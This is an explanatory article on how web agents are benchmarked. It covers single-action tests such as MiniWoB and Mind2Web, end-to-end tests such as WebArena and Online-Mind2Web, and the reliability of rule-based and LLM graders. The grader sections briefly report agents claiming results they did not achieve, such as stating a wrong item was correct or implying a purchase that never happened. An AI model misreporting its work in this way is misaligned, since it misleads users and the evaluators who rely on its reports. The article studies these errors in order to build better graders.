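# Benchmarking web agents: whole multi-step tasks versus single browser actions

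## What a web agent does and how it is tested

A web agent is a program in which a language model reads web pages and issues browser actions, such as clicking a link or typing into a field, to reach a goal that a person states in ordinary language. The goal may be as small as finding the date of an old order, or it may require visiting dozens of pages across several sites. Researchers test web agents in two main ways. In a single-action test, the situation is already set up and the agent has to perform one browser action or one small interaction, such as setting a date. In an end-to-end test, the agent gets only the goal and a starting page, and is scored on whether it completes the whole task. The results often differ, and an agent that clicks and types almost without error may still be unable to complete a purchase.

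### One order, step by step

*WebSuite* (Li and Waldo, 2024) includes a bare practice shop for web agents. One of its tasks is to order a MacBook Pro with an M3 chip and no extra customizations, for delivery to John Doe at a street address in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The shop has a search function, an item page with buttons for the customizations, a checkout page with a shipping form, and a confirmation page.

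The agent begins with that goal and the shop's front page. The form in which the language model receives the page depends on the set-up. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a set of imitation websites that researchers can run on their own machines, offers three forms: the page's HTML, which is the code the browser uses to draw it; a screenshot; or the accessibility tree, a trimmed version of the page's structure that lists each element with its role (such as link or button), text and properties. The accessibility tree keeps most of the structure but is much shorter than the HTML. The difference in length matters because real pages are crowded, with an average of 1,135 elements per page on the websites collected for *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023).

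The model then picks an action from a short list: click, hover, type, press a key, scroll, switch tabs, go back or open an address. If the model's output is "put this laptop in the cart", the browser cannot execute it until it has been turned into a click on the right element or screen position. Researchers call this step grounding. In Zhou and colleagues' set-up, every element has a number, so the model only has to choose one from a list. The "Add to Cart" button might be element 1582, and the action is a click on 1582. An agent that works from screenshots has to produce coordinates instead, and it may click the wrong thing if they are slightly off. On some pages, the agent has to use screenshots. In the tests behind *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, the agents edited spreadsheets in Office for the web.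 It draws much of its interface as a picture, so a program cannot read the cells from the page's code.

The browser carries out the action, the site responds with a new page, and the loop starts again. A step is one pass through this loop, in which the agent reads the page and issues one action. If nothing goes wrong, the laptop order might go as follows.

| Step | Page | Action | Checkpoint reached |
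|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Front page | Type the laptop's name into the search box | |
| 2 | Front page | Click the search icon | Search made |
| 3 | Results | Click the link to the right laptop | Item opened |
| 4 | Item page | Add it to the cart, leaving the customizations alone | Laptop in cart |
| 5–8 | Checkout | Fill in name, street, city and postcode, one field per step | |
| 9 | Checkout | Submit the form | Shipping filled in, order placed |
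| 10 | Confirmation | Stop | |

A run's trajectory is the full record of the pages the agent saw and the actions it took. A checkpoint is an intermediate state or result that the tester checks for during the run. The four checkpoints in the table follow Li and Waldo, who designed their shop so that a page's address contains the relevant history. The address of the results page contains the search terms, and the address of the checkout page contains the cart.

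Agents get step 10 wrong both by continuing too long and by stopping too early. In early trials, Li and Waldo found agents clicking a single element dozens of times. Zhou and colleagues told their agents to stop if a task seemed impossible, and GPT-4 then gave up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks. Testers cap runs to stop agents that continue too long. A step budget is the largest number of steps a run may take before the tester's program stops it, and a time limit is the longest clock time it may take.

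Zhou and colleagues also define the loop formally, separating what the agent observes from the state of the site. The environment consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a set of observations $O$ and a transition function $T: S \times A \to S$. At step $t$ the agent chooses an action $a_t$ based on the goal, the current observation $o_t$, and the earlier actions and observations. The site then moves from state $s_t$ to $s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t)$. A reward function computes the score from the whole sequence of actions and states. The state includes things that no page displays, such as the shop's order database, so a grader can check facts the agent never saw. $T$ is deterministic, so the same click in the same state always has the same result; nobody can guarantee that for a real shop. The agents that Zhou and colleagues tested got only the goal, the current page and the previous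 action, rather than the full history.

### Turning runs into rates

Suppose an agent attempts the laptop order ten times. All ten runs get through the search, eight open the right laptop, six put it in the cart, and three complete the shipping form and place the order. (These numbers are invented.) The task success rate is the share of runs that complete the whole task, here 30%. The checkpoint completion rate is the share of all checkpoints reached, including those in failed runs. Ten runs with four checkpoints each make 40 checkpoints, and the agent reached 10 + 8 + 6 + 3 = 27 of them, or 67.5%. The conditional pass rate is the share of runs that pass a checkpoint among those that reached the one before it. It is 80% for opening the laptop, 75% for the cart and 50% for the shipping form.

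The same ten runs can therefore be reported as 30% or 67.5%, and published results use both kinds of score. The leaderboard for OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long desktop and web tasks, has a column for each. The research group Epoch AI charts the percentage of tasks in which every checkpoint passes, and also records the average fraction of checkpoints satisfied per task.

An older case is the simulated shop of Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, where the agent earns partial credit for a product that is nearly right. The reward for a purchase is

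$$r = r_{\text{type}} \cdot \frac{\text{attributes matched} + \text{options matched} + \text{price within limit (1 or 0)}}{\text{attributes asked for} + \text{options asked for} + 1}$$

where $r_{\text{type}}$ is low if the agent bought a different sort of thing altogether. A shopper who asks for two attributes, one option and a maximum price has set four requirements, and a product of the right type that meets three of them earns 0.75. Success means $r = 1$. The best agent averaged 62.4 points out of 100, yet it met every requirement only 28.7% of the time.

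### The parts of a benchmark

A web benchmark has an environment, a set of tasks, limits on each run, and a grader. Benchmarks differ most in the environment.

The simplest test environment is a synthetic page written for the test, with little more on it than an address form, for example. It is cheap and behaves identically every time, but it doesn't much resemble a real shopping site. Recorded pages are more realistic. For Mind2Web, people carried out tasks on real websites while software saved each page. However, the recording contains only the pages on the route the person took. If that person found the laptop through the search box and the agent opens a "Laptops" menu instead, there is no saved page to show it, and the task fails even though the menu might have worked just as well. Deng and colleagues acknowledge such false negatives.

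A self-hosted site is a working website that the testers run themselves. The agent can explore, make mistakes and undo them, and the testers can restore the site to its starting state. However, *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that in several earlier self-hosted benchmarks, including WebArena, changes made during one task persist into the next. For example, a laptop left in the cart by one run would still be there when the next run began. *WebArena-Pro* resets each application before every task. Few self-hosted benchmarks have more than a handful of sites, because it is hard to build a convincing replica of a modern website. *WebAnything* (2026) tries to solve this by automatically rebuilding real sites as working copies, and its environments support 12,984 tasks.

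Live sites offer the breadth directly. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) assembled 300 tasks on 136 of them. But live sites change. When Xue and colleagues rechecked 650 of the Mind2Web tasks, 47% were no longer valid or had outdated reference trajectories. Some sites also block automated visitors, and an agent that completes a laptop order on a live site makes a real purchase.

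A task usually consists of a sentence or two, a starting page and often an account that is already logged in. The amount of detail in the wording makes a large difference. Deng and colleagues contrast a question about tomorrow's weather in New York with an instruction to type the city into the location field, click the search button and choose the tab for tomorrow. Both lead to the same page, but the agent doesn't have to plan the steps when given the instruction. Zhou and colleagues also included some impossible tasks, such as finding a phone number that the shop does not publish, where the correct response is to report that there is no answer.

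Limits vary considerably, even between similar tests. Li and Waldo allow 300 seconds for a shopping task. Kerboua and colleagues allow 50 browser actions. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), which evaluates agents on several benchmarks, lists 15 steps for small synthetic tasks, 30 for WebArena and 50 for complex work in the business software ServiceNow. Artificial Analysis allows 120 turns and two hours for most of its office tasks. Its agents may combine several browser actions in one call, so a turn is not quite the same as a step as defined above.

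The grader determines whether the run succeeded. It can compare the agent's answer with a reference answer or inspect the site. Li and Waldo check for a visit to the confirmation page with the right cart and shipping address, while WebArena's checks can query a site's database. When no simple rule works, testers use an LLM judge, a language model that determines from the trajectory whether the agent completed a task or checkpoint. Xue and colleagues' judge agreed with human graders about 85% of the time, which makes it useful, but scores based on it may be off by a few points.

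Web agent benchmarks became more realistic over roughly a decade. *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) introduced the small synthetic tasks known as MiniWoB and had agents use low-level mouse and keyboard actions. WebShop (2022) used 1.18 million products scraped from Amazon, and its best model succeeded 29% of the time, compared with 59% for human experts. Mind2Web (2023) used recordings of 137 real websites. The model that did best on single steps got 52.0% of them right, but it got every step right in only 5.2% of tasks. WebArena (2023) had 812 tasks on self-hosted sites. The best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of them, while people completed 78.24% of a sample. Leading agents now score close to the maximum on some browser benchmarks, such as 98% on Artificial Analysis' office tasks, but still fail many tasks on others, such as WebArena-Pro, where the best score is 62.3%.

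### The laptop order in both kinds of test

A single-action test based on the laptop order might open the checkout page with the right laptop already in the cart and ask the agent to enter "John Doe" in the name field. The agent only has to find the field and type the name. The tester has already worked out that the order starts with a search, picked the right laptop from the results, skipped the customizations, reached the checkout and chosen the agent's subgoal.

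In the end-to-end version, the agent gets only the front page and the order, and has to find the right pages itself. If it opens the model with the M3 Pro chip instead of the M3, it fails even if it fills in the shipping form perfectly. Li and Waldo illustrate the difference with privacy settings. An agent that can click an item when told to may still be unable to change a profile to "Friends Only" when the instructions don't mention the menu that leads to the privacy page.

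A single-action test also doesn't measure whether an agent can recover from a wrong click, because the next test begins from a fresh page. The agent doesn't need to detect when it has finished, either. Li and Waldo end some of their single-action tests automatically after a set number of logged actions, so that an agent that does the right thing and then keeps clicking can still pass.

The main thing the end-to-end test leaves out is the reason for a failure. An agent that never gets past the search never reaches the shipping form, so even a hundred such runs would provide no evidence of whether it can fill one in. The test records the same failure for an agent that did everything correctly up to the postcode.

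Some tests fall in between. Deng and colleagues give the agent the overall goal, a recorded page and the list of correct actions so far, and ask for the next one. The agent has to work out the subgoal, but it doesn't have to reach the page itself. In the laptop order, an agent that picks the wrong laptop at step 3 is still shown the right item page at step 4, and the mistake counts as one wrong step in the step score.

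## How single-action tests work and what they miss

### Small pages with one exercise each

The MiniWoB tasks of Shi and colleagues are web pages with one exercise each. Each page is 160 pixels wide and 210 high, and comes with a line of text stating the goal. The tasks include choosing a given date with a date picker, setting a slider to a value, clicking a link inside a particular tab, and filling in a login form. The *Environments List* from Farama, the foundation that now maintains the collection, describes more than a hundred tasks.

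Usually, the agent clicks and types until the run ends, for example because it has pressed "Submit", and the page then returns a reward of +1 for success or −1 for failure. In *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration*, Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018) report the share of runs that earn +1, so an average reward of 0.5 corresponds to a success rate of 75%. Some tasks can give partial credit. In the flight searches, the reward is the fraction of requested details, such as the departure city, that the agent got right, but it drops to −1 if a required field is empty or the agent leaves the page. Liu and colleagues turned partial credit off so that all their MiniWoB scores would measure the same thing.

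They also added harder tasks to create MiniWoB++. In the new tasks, the form fields change order, the instructions use synonyms for the labels on the page, or there are up to twelve boxes to tick instead of six. A perfect agent needs between 2 and 13 steps for the tasks they list. Their baseline agent, which learned by imitating people and then by trial and error, succeeded in 98% of runs with the ordinary checkbox task and in none with the large one. It tended to press "Submit" before it had ticked every box, and it sometimes ticked and unticked the same box repeatedly. Their own training method raised the score on the large task to 84%. These are old results from small, specially trained models, but they show a useful property of MiniWoB, which is that the page responds to whatever the agent does, so a wrong click can affect the rest of the task. Researchers later chained MiniWoB tasks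 together to study the effect of length directly.

The pages leave out most of what surrounds a widget on a real site, so a perfect score on the date-picker task shows only that an agent can operate that date picker when it is already on the screen. Deng and colleagues counted an average of 28 elements per page in MiniWoB++, compared with more than a thousand on the real pages they recorded. Timing is missing too. Farama offers versions of six tasks without animations or delays, and sets aside five others in which the agent has to wait, for example before it may click a second button. An agent faces the same kind of problem on a real site when a shop takes three seconds to update the delivery price.

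MiniWoB remains in use. The *MiniWoB* documentation page for EvalScope, a toolkit that runs model evaluations, describes the benchmark as a test of short tasks such as clicking, form filling, scrolling and dragging, with success measured by the reward from the task's web page.

### The next action on a recorded page

In Mind2Web, the agent only has to name the next action on each saved page. An action consists of a target element and an operation, which can be clicking, typing, or selecting a menu option. Typing and selecting also need a value, such as the text to type. Hovering and pressing Enter count as clicks.

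Deng and colleagues defined four metrics, which most later work on the dataset uses:

- Element accuracy is the share of steps in which the agent chose an acceptable element. If the target is a button with text inside it, the text is acceptable too, since clicking either does the same thing.
- Operation F1 measures how well the words of the predicted operation, including any typed value, match the words of the recorded one. If $P$ is the share of the agent's words that appear in the recording and $R$ is the share of the recording's words that the agent produced, then $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$.
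- Step success rate is the share of steps in which both the element and the operation are correct.
- Task success rate is the share of tasks in which every step is correct.

Suppose the person's first four actions in the laptop order were to search for "macbook pro m3", click the search icon, open the right laptop and put it in the cart. The agent leaves a word out of the search and later picks the M3 Pro model by mistake.

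| Step | Person's action | Agent's action | Element | Operation F1 | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Type "macbook pro m3" in the search box | Type "macbook pro" in the search box | Correct | 0.86 | Wrong |
| 2 | Click the search icon | Click the search icon | Correct | 1.00 | Correct |
| 3 | Click the M3 laptop | Click the M3 Pro laptop | Wrong | 1.00 | Wrong |
| 4 | Click "Add to Cart" | Click "Add to Cart" | Correct | 1.00 | Correct |

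In step 1 the agent's operation has three words (type, macbook, pro), and all three are in the recording, so $P = 1$. The recording has four words, so $R = 3/4$ and $F_1 = 1.5/1.75 \approx 0.86$. For the whole task, element accuracy is 75%, operation F1 averages 96%, step success is 50% and task success is zero. When there is more than one task, Deng and colleagues average the step metrics within each task first and then across tasks, so a fourteen-step task counts the same as a four-step task.

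Operation F1 is the least informative of the four. The click on the wrong laptop gets full marks because clicking was the right kind of action. *Ponder & Press* (2024) reports that an agent that answers "click" at every step scores above 80% on this metric, since most of the recorded actions are clicks. Task success had the opposite problem for years, because hardly any agent achieved it. *AgentBench* (2023), a collection of tests for language model agents, made step success its main Mind2Web metric because even the best models completed fewer than 10% of whole tasks.

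Step success also depends on how the researchers present the page. A recorded page was too long for the models of 2023, so Deng and colleagues built a two-stage agent, MindAct. A small model ranks all the elements and keeps the top 50, and a larger one chooses among them through multiple-choice questions with five elements and a "none" option. On new tasks from familiar websites, the right element was among the 50 in 88.9% of cases, so the larger model could not have scored much higher than that even with perfect choices. The best step success was 52.0% on those websites and fell to 38.9% on websites that MindAct had not seen in training. GPT-3.5 found the right element only about a fifth of the time. It often chose "none", apparently because the task couldn't be finished on the current page, even though the agent only had to take the next step.

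### What the recording hides

Every recorded step starts from the state the person had reached, so the agent never has to deal with the results of its own mistakes, such as choosing the wrong laptop at step 3. In a real shop, clicking "Add to Cart" at step 4 would have put that laptop in the cart, and doing the remaining steps well would have made the agent more likely to buy it.

The score can also be too harsh. The search for "macbook pro" at step 1 counts as an error, although it would probably have brought up the right laptop along with a few others. An agent that presses Enter in the search box instead of clicking the icon gets the same results from most shops, but the step is marked wrong because the agent named a different element. The problem is worse for the shipping form, whose four fields can be filled in any of 24 orders, while the recording contains only one. *ScribeAgent* (2024),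 which presents a web agent trained on records of people's work, argues that this evaluation's limitations cause it to underestimate the agent, and reports an average increase of 8% in element accuracy and task success after addressing them.

The recordings are also tidier than ordinary browsing. Deng and colleagues had their annotators explore each site beforehand, close any pop-ups and clear the checks sites use to block bots. They then removed leftover steps, such as closing an advertisement, from the recorded sequences. This avoids ambiguity about the next action, but they acknowledge that such interruptions are a significant part of the real web.

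*GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (2024) keeps the four offline metrics but also tests the same agents on live sites to better measure whole-task success.

### Forty tasks, offline and live

In *WebCanvas*, Pan, Kong and colleagues (2024) compared agents on recorded pages and on live sites. They took Mind2Web tasks that still worked on the live sites and marked the "key nodes" in each, the checkpoints that any route to the goal has to pass. They then ran three agents on 40 of these tasks, chosen at random, in both settings. The agents were MindAct, which had been trained on Mind2Web recordings of other tasks, and two general models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

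| Agent | Offline: step success | Offline: task success | Live: checkpoint completion | Live: task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindAct | 44.3% | 10.0% | 25.5% | 7.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 15.5% | 2.5% | 35.4% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4 | 28.4% | 5.0% | 41.1% | 10.0% |

Choosing an agent by its step success on recorded pages would have meant choosing MindAct, which led by a wide margin there but made the least progress on live websites. GPT-3.5 got fewer than one in six recorded steps right, yet it passed more than a third of the live checkpoints.

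The evidence for this reversal is weaker than the table suggests. The live task success rates of 7.5% and 10% are three and four tasks out of 40. That difference means nothing by itself, so the reversal depends on the checkpoint completion rate, where the gap between MindAct and GPT-4 is 15.6 points. When Pan and colleagues ran GPT-4 three times on their full live test set of 104 tasks, its completion rate had a standard deviation of about 3 points. Chance variation between runs is therefore unlikely to explain a gap of that size, although the choice of 40 tasks adds uncertainty of its own. GPT-4 also leads under a more lenient count that lets a run miss one checkpoint and still pass, completing 10 of the 40 tasks to MindAct's 5.

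It's harder to say why the order changed. Pan and colleagues suggest that MindAct had learned the websites as they were a year earlier and adapted poorly to the current ones, and that the offline score wrongly penalized GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for valid actions that differed from the recording. Live agents also have to cope with their own errors. The experiment changed all of these things at once, along with the metric, which went from step success, which compares actions, to checkpoint completion, which compares states. It therefore can't show how much each change contributed. It does show that an agent's rank on recorded pages didn't predict its rank on live ones, at least for these three agents from 2023 and 2024.

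### Letting the agent try again

In *Sentry*, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026) change one rule of the recorded-page test to measure whether agents recover from errors. The original test can't measure this because it moves on to the next step even after a wrong action. In their version, Mind2Web Replay, the agent sees the goal and a list of labelled elements containing all the acceptable targets and up to 30 wrong ones. If its action matches the recording, the page advances. If not, the agent stays where it is, receives feedback based on the recorded answer, and may try again until its budget runs out.

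The score for a task is the fraction of recorded steps that the agent completed in order. For $M$ tasks, where task $i$ has $N_i$ steps and the agent completed $C_i$ of them, the average is

$$\bar{r} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{C_i}{N_i}.$$

In the laptop example, suppose the agent adds the missing "m3" after its first search is rejected, but then keeps choosing the M3 Pro model until it runs out of attempts. It has completed two of the four steps and scores 0.5. The original step success was also 50%, but that included credit for clicking "Add to Cart", which the agent in Replay never reaches.

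On 100 tasks, an agent based on the small open model Qwen3.5-9B averaged 0.42 and completed 32 in full. With Sentry, a program that detects failures and gives the agent advice drawn from earlier recoveries, it averaged 0.736 and completed 55. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing these figures with the original Mind2Web scores, because the agent now gets more than one attempt per step.

Replay falls between the two kinds of test. A mistake now has consequences, and the agent has to work out what to do differently. But Replay alerts the agent to the mistake by rejecting the action, whereas a live shop would open the page of the wrong laptop and the agent would have to notice the error itself. Replay also still accepts only actions that match the recording, so an agent has to abandon a perfectly good plan if it follows a different route.

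### Pointing at the right place

Other tests measure only grounding from screenshots. *SeeClick* (2024) adapted Mind2Web for this by counting a click as correct if it fell inside the target element's box. Dedicated grounding tests drop the larger task and give the agent one screenshot and one instruction, and the agent returns a point.

*ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,581 pairs of screenshots and instructions from 23 applications and three operating systems. People with at least five years' experience of each program took the screenshots, during their normal work where possible, and marked the target of each instruction. At least two annotators then checked that each instruction fitted only one place on the screen. The programs are desktop software such as Photoshop, AutoCAD and Excel rather than websites, but crowded toolbars cause similar difficulties in a browser.

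The targets take up only 0.07% of the screenshot's area on average, equivalent to a square about 38 pixels wide on a 1920 by 1080 screen. The best model in early 2025 hit 18.9% of them. Li and colleagues raised this to 48.1% without further training. They had GPT-4o guess which part of the screen to search, cropped the image to that part and repeated the process, so that the target took up more of the image.

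Models have since come close to the maximum score. *MHVF* (2026) lists 87.9% for GPT-5.5 with a similar cropping method, and *GroundAnything* (2026) gives 93.17% for GPT-6 Astra. *GroundingPI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra hits 98.9% of text targets in office software but only about 85% of icons in programming tools.

Newer tests require finer or less direct pointing, and scores are lower again. *PointerBench* (Sacco, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) has 1,500 items, with targets that include the thin line between two spreadsheet columns and the gap between two letters. Claude Fable 5 had the best overall score, 83.2%, but scored only 69.6% on text documents. It scored 97.6% on spreadsheets overall, yet missed more than a fifth of the handles for changing a row's height. No leading model succeeded more than half the time when told to place the cursor directly before, after or between words.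 Web agents need to do this often when editing documents, but almost never when ordering laptops.

*GUI-Primitives* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning about interfaces, reports a much larger gap: Claude Opus 4.7 scored 32.4% and people scored 96.9%. However, the people and the models followed different protocols, so some of the difference may come from the scoring.

All these scores measure only grounding, because the instruction already identifies the target and the test ends after the click. A model could score 100% and still be unable to choose which button to press next.

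### Why researchers keep using them

Single-action tests take few computing resources to run. Pan and colleagues report that MiniWoB++ needs less than 1 GB of disk space and Mind2Web about 10 GB, while WebArena, with its self-hosted sites, needs more than 100 GB. Single-action tests are also safe. When the person recording a Mind2Web task reached an action with real consequences, such as booking an appointment, the software saved the click without carrying it out. An agent can therefore attempt that click repeatedly without making a booking.

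The results are also easy to repeat, because a saved page doesn't change. Deng and colleagues evaluated three models five times with different random groupings of the answer options, and the standard deviation of step success was less than one percentage point in every case. In Pan and colleagues' live tests, the standard deviation of task success reached 4 points for one model. The comparison isn't exact, since the sources of variation and the number of scored items differ. But a developer will find out sooner whether a small change improved an agent by testing it on thousands of recorded steps than on a hundred live tasks.

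The strongest reason to use a single-action test is that it can isolate the cause of a failure. Sacco and colleagues point out that an end-to-end score mixes failures of reasoning, grounding, execution and control of the environment. In their own results, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 3.1% on PointerBench. The instructions asked for pixel positions on a 1024 by 768 image, but the model mostly answered on a scale from 0 to 1000 in each direction. For a target in the exact centre, at (512, 384), it would answer (500, 500), which is more than 100 pixels too low. When Sacco and colleagues converted the answers to the right scale, the score rose to 78.1%. Qwen3.8 Max had the same problem, and its score rose from 2.8% to 55.4%. In an end-to-end test, an agent with this fault would have clicked in the wrong places and failed almost every task, and the task success rate alone would not have shown that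 the fix was to change the units.

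## How end-to-end tests decide that a task was done

An end-to-end test lets the agent take any route to the goal, so a grader can't simply compare its clicks with a recording. If the task is to order a laptop, for example, the grader has to look for evidence of the order in the shop's data, the agent's final answer or the trajectory. Any of these can mislead, and the choice of grader can more than double the measured success rate for the same runs.

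### Checking the state of the site

After the laptop run, a state check would query the shop's database for a new order with the M3 model, no customizations and the address in Cambridge. The result doesn't depend on the steps the agent took or on what it reports. But someone has to write a rule for every task, and the rule covers only the outcomes that person thought of.

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) describes a task on a classified-ads site where the agent must find a Google Pixel phone and make an offer in a comment. If two listings fit but the rule that checks the task expects the comment under one of them, an agent that comments on the other fails despite doing what the user asked.

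A state check can also pass a run it shouldn't. If the agent orders the right laptop and an unwanted case, a rule that checks only for the laptop order still passes the run. Some runs also reach the right result by luck. For *Hippo* (2026), which presents a method for agents to learn from past runs, two people reviewed 200 WebArena runs that the official grader had accepted, half of which an LLM judge had flagged as "fortuitous" successes. The two people reached the same clear verdict on 194 runs and agreed with the judge on 183 of those, so they confirmed at least 83 of the 100 flagged runs. The sample was chosen to be half flagged and half unflagged, so it doesn't show how common lucky passes are.

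### Matching the answer

When the task is a question, the grader can compare the agent's answer with a reference answer. One WebArena task asks which national park is closest to the largest city in Maine. Lù and colleagues point out that an agent fails if it replies in a full sentence that the park closest to Portland is Acadia National Park, because the rule accepts only the park's name.

A language model can do the comparison more flexibly. *TimeWarp* (2026), which tests agents on old and new versions of websites, uses a model as the judge and gives it the reference answer. The judge's verdicts matched people's on 98.5% of 200 runs. In a smaller check, the judge wrongly failed a list whose items were correct but in a different order from the reference.

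A correct answer also doesn't prove that the agent used the site. In *Emergence WebVoyager*, Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) audited WebVoyager, a widely used set of 643 tasks on 15 live websites. They found that about 15% of the tasks made little use of a web agent's abilities, often because the answer was a well-known fact, such as the men's 100 metres world record. A model can probably answer such questions from its training data. Xue and colleagues built an agent that only searched Google and opened one of the results, and it completed 51% of 100 sampled WebVoyager tasks.

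### Judging the trajectory

An LLM judge needs neither a database nor a reference answer, but its verdict depends on what the tester shows it. *FocusMem* (2026), which evaluates a memory system for agents, uses different judges for different benchmarks. For WebVoyager, the judge is given the final answer and the last five screenshots, so it may miss a wrong filter set early in a long run. For Online-Mind2Web, the benchmark of 300 live tasks by Xue and colleagues, the judge is given up to fifty screenshots but not the final answer, so an agent that opens the right page and then reports the wrong price could pass.

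Lù and colleagues found that judges tend to believe the agent. In one run, the user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the cart and stopped, but the judge concluded that it had bought the cereal. In another, the agent was supposed to open the item in the second row and second column but opened one from the first row. It wrote in its reasoning that this was the right item, and the judge accepted that.

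The opposite error may be getting more common as agents gain new tools. In *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research*, Müller describes an agent that runs code to extract data from pages. The agent is from Browser Use, the company he co-founded. A judge that sees only screenshots may find no evidence of where the data came from and wrongly mark it as made up.

### How often graders are wrong

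*AgentRewardBench* measures these errors against human labels. Lù and colleagues collected 1,302 trajectories from agents based on four models, on tasks from five benchmarks. Six web-agent researchers reviewed the trajectories and recorded whether the agent succeeded, whether it risked unwanted side effects and whether it repeated actions without making progress.

Lù and colleagues then compared the success labels with the verdicts of 12 LLM judges and of the benchmarks' own rules. If $TP$ is the number of successful runs that a grader passes, $FP$ the number of failed runs it passes and $FN$ the number of successful runs it fails, then

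$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}.$$

Dividing recall by precision gives $(TP+FP)/(TP+FN)$, which is the measured number of successes divided by the true number. The last column of the table shows this ratio for the rules and five of the judges.

| Grader | Precision | Recall | Measured ÷ true successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% | 0.67 |
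| GPT-4o, with the final accessibility tree | 69.8% | 83.1% | 1.19 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the final screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% | 1.10 |
| AER-C, with a caption of the final screenshot | 67.7% | 71.9% | 1.06 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, with the final accessibility tree | 64.3% | 89.8% | 1.40 |
| NNetNav, with summaries of how the pages changed | 52.5% | 82.4% | 1.57 |

The rules counted only about two thirds of the successful runs. The judges made the opposite error, and even the best one was wrong about 30% of the runs it passed. No judge was best on all five benchmarks. GPT-4o with the accessibility tree had the highest precision of the judges on WebArena, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on VisualWebArena, a version with tasks that depend on images. The rules' precision also varied. It was 100% on one set of business software tasks but only 25% on AssistantBench, where agents research questions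 on the open web.

These errors don't affect all agents equally, as the WebArena success rates show.

| Agent's model | People | GPT-4o judge | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

Human graders scored GPT-4o nine points higher than Qwen2.5-VL, but both automatic graders, the rules and the judge, ranked Qwen2.5-VL first. Comparing the rules with the judge would not have exposed the wrong order, because they agreed on it.

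The human labels also contain errors. When a second person reviewed one agent's WebArena runs, the two reviewers agreed on whether the agent had succeeded 89.3% of the time. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert rechecked 30 runs that appeared to be among the benchmark's best successes and found that 8 had failed. In one, the agent was asked to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot but opened one with a phone screenshot. If the other labels overcount successes similarly, the rules undercount them by less than the table suggests, and some judges' precision may be even lower.

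Undercounting continues with newer models. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.5 on 165 WebArena tasks in four set-ups, and people reviewed the runs that the official grader had failed. The review raised the success rate by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. In the best set-up, the count rose from 51 tasks (30.9%) to 63 (38.2%). Typical causes were correct answers in the wrong format and changes to the site that the grading rule missed. But reviewing only failed runs can only raise the score, because any lucky or mistaken passes stay in the count. The official score may therefore be too low by less than the full correction.

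### Online-Mind2Web and WebJudge

In 2025, Xue and colleagues tested six agents on Online-Mind2Web and had at least two people label every run. OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%. The other four (SeeAct, Browser Use, Claude Computer Use 3.5 and Agent-E) scored between 28.0% and 30.7%. Several agents had much higher reported scores on WebVoyager, some close to 90%. Xue and colleagues attribute the difference partly to WebVoyager's easier tasks. Their search-only agent, which had completed half of the WebVoyager sample, scored 22% on Online-Mind2Web.

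A task counted as easy if a person needed up to five steps, medium for six to ten, and hard for eleven or more. Average success fell by 31.6 percentage points from easy to medium tasks and by another 15.4 from medium to hard. Given the overall scores, these drops imply averages of roughly 66%, 34% and 19%. Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 90.4% of the easy tasks and Operator 83.1%, so Operator's overall lead came entirely from the longer tasks.

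Human review is slow, so Xue and colleagues also built WebJudge, an LLM judge that works in three stages:

1. It lists the key points of the task. For the laptop order, these might be the M3 chip, no extra customizations, the right address and a completed order.
2. It describes each screenshot, rates its relevance from 1 to 5, and keeps those above a threshold. This retains evidence from the middle of a long run without overloading the model.
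3. It reads the task, the key points, the selected screenshots and the list of actions, and returns success or failure.

WebJudge ignores the agent's final response because agents sometimes claim things that didn't happen. The OSU NLP Group's official *Online-Mind2Web Leaderboard* requires anyone submitting automatic scores to ignore it too, and lists human and automatic results separately.

With OpenAI's o4-mini as the underlying model, WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of runs, and its success rates differed from theirs by an average of 3.8 points. The gap in success rates is much smaller than the share of disagreements because wrong passes and wrong failures partly cancel out. A judge can therefore be good enough to estimate an agent's overall score but still be unreliable about any particular run. In *StructAgent* (2026), a similar judge wrongly passed 7 of 150 runs and wrongly failed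 14. It made 21 mistakes (14%), but the success rate was only 7 runs, or 4.7 points, too low.

A judge's rate of agreement with people also has to be compared with a baseline. If an agent succeeds 30% of the time, a judge that marks every run as a failure agrees with people on 70% of runs. WebJudge clearly does better than that, but its agreement was lowest for the two strongest agents, at 82.3% and 83.7%. On *AgentRewardBench*, the o4-mini version reached a precision of 82.0%, close to that of rule-based checks, but it was so strict that it estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate on WebArena at 33.3% instead of 55.1%.

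A newer judge, NavEval, also uses the requests that a page sends to its server, which can show whether a filter took effect. *WebRetriever* (2026) reports that NavEval's verdicts matched people's on 97.0% of runs by three of the weaker agents, compared with 87.0% for WebJudge. NavEval used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the extra evidence may not account for the whole improvement.

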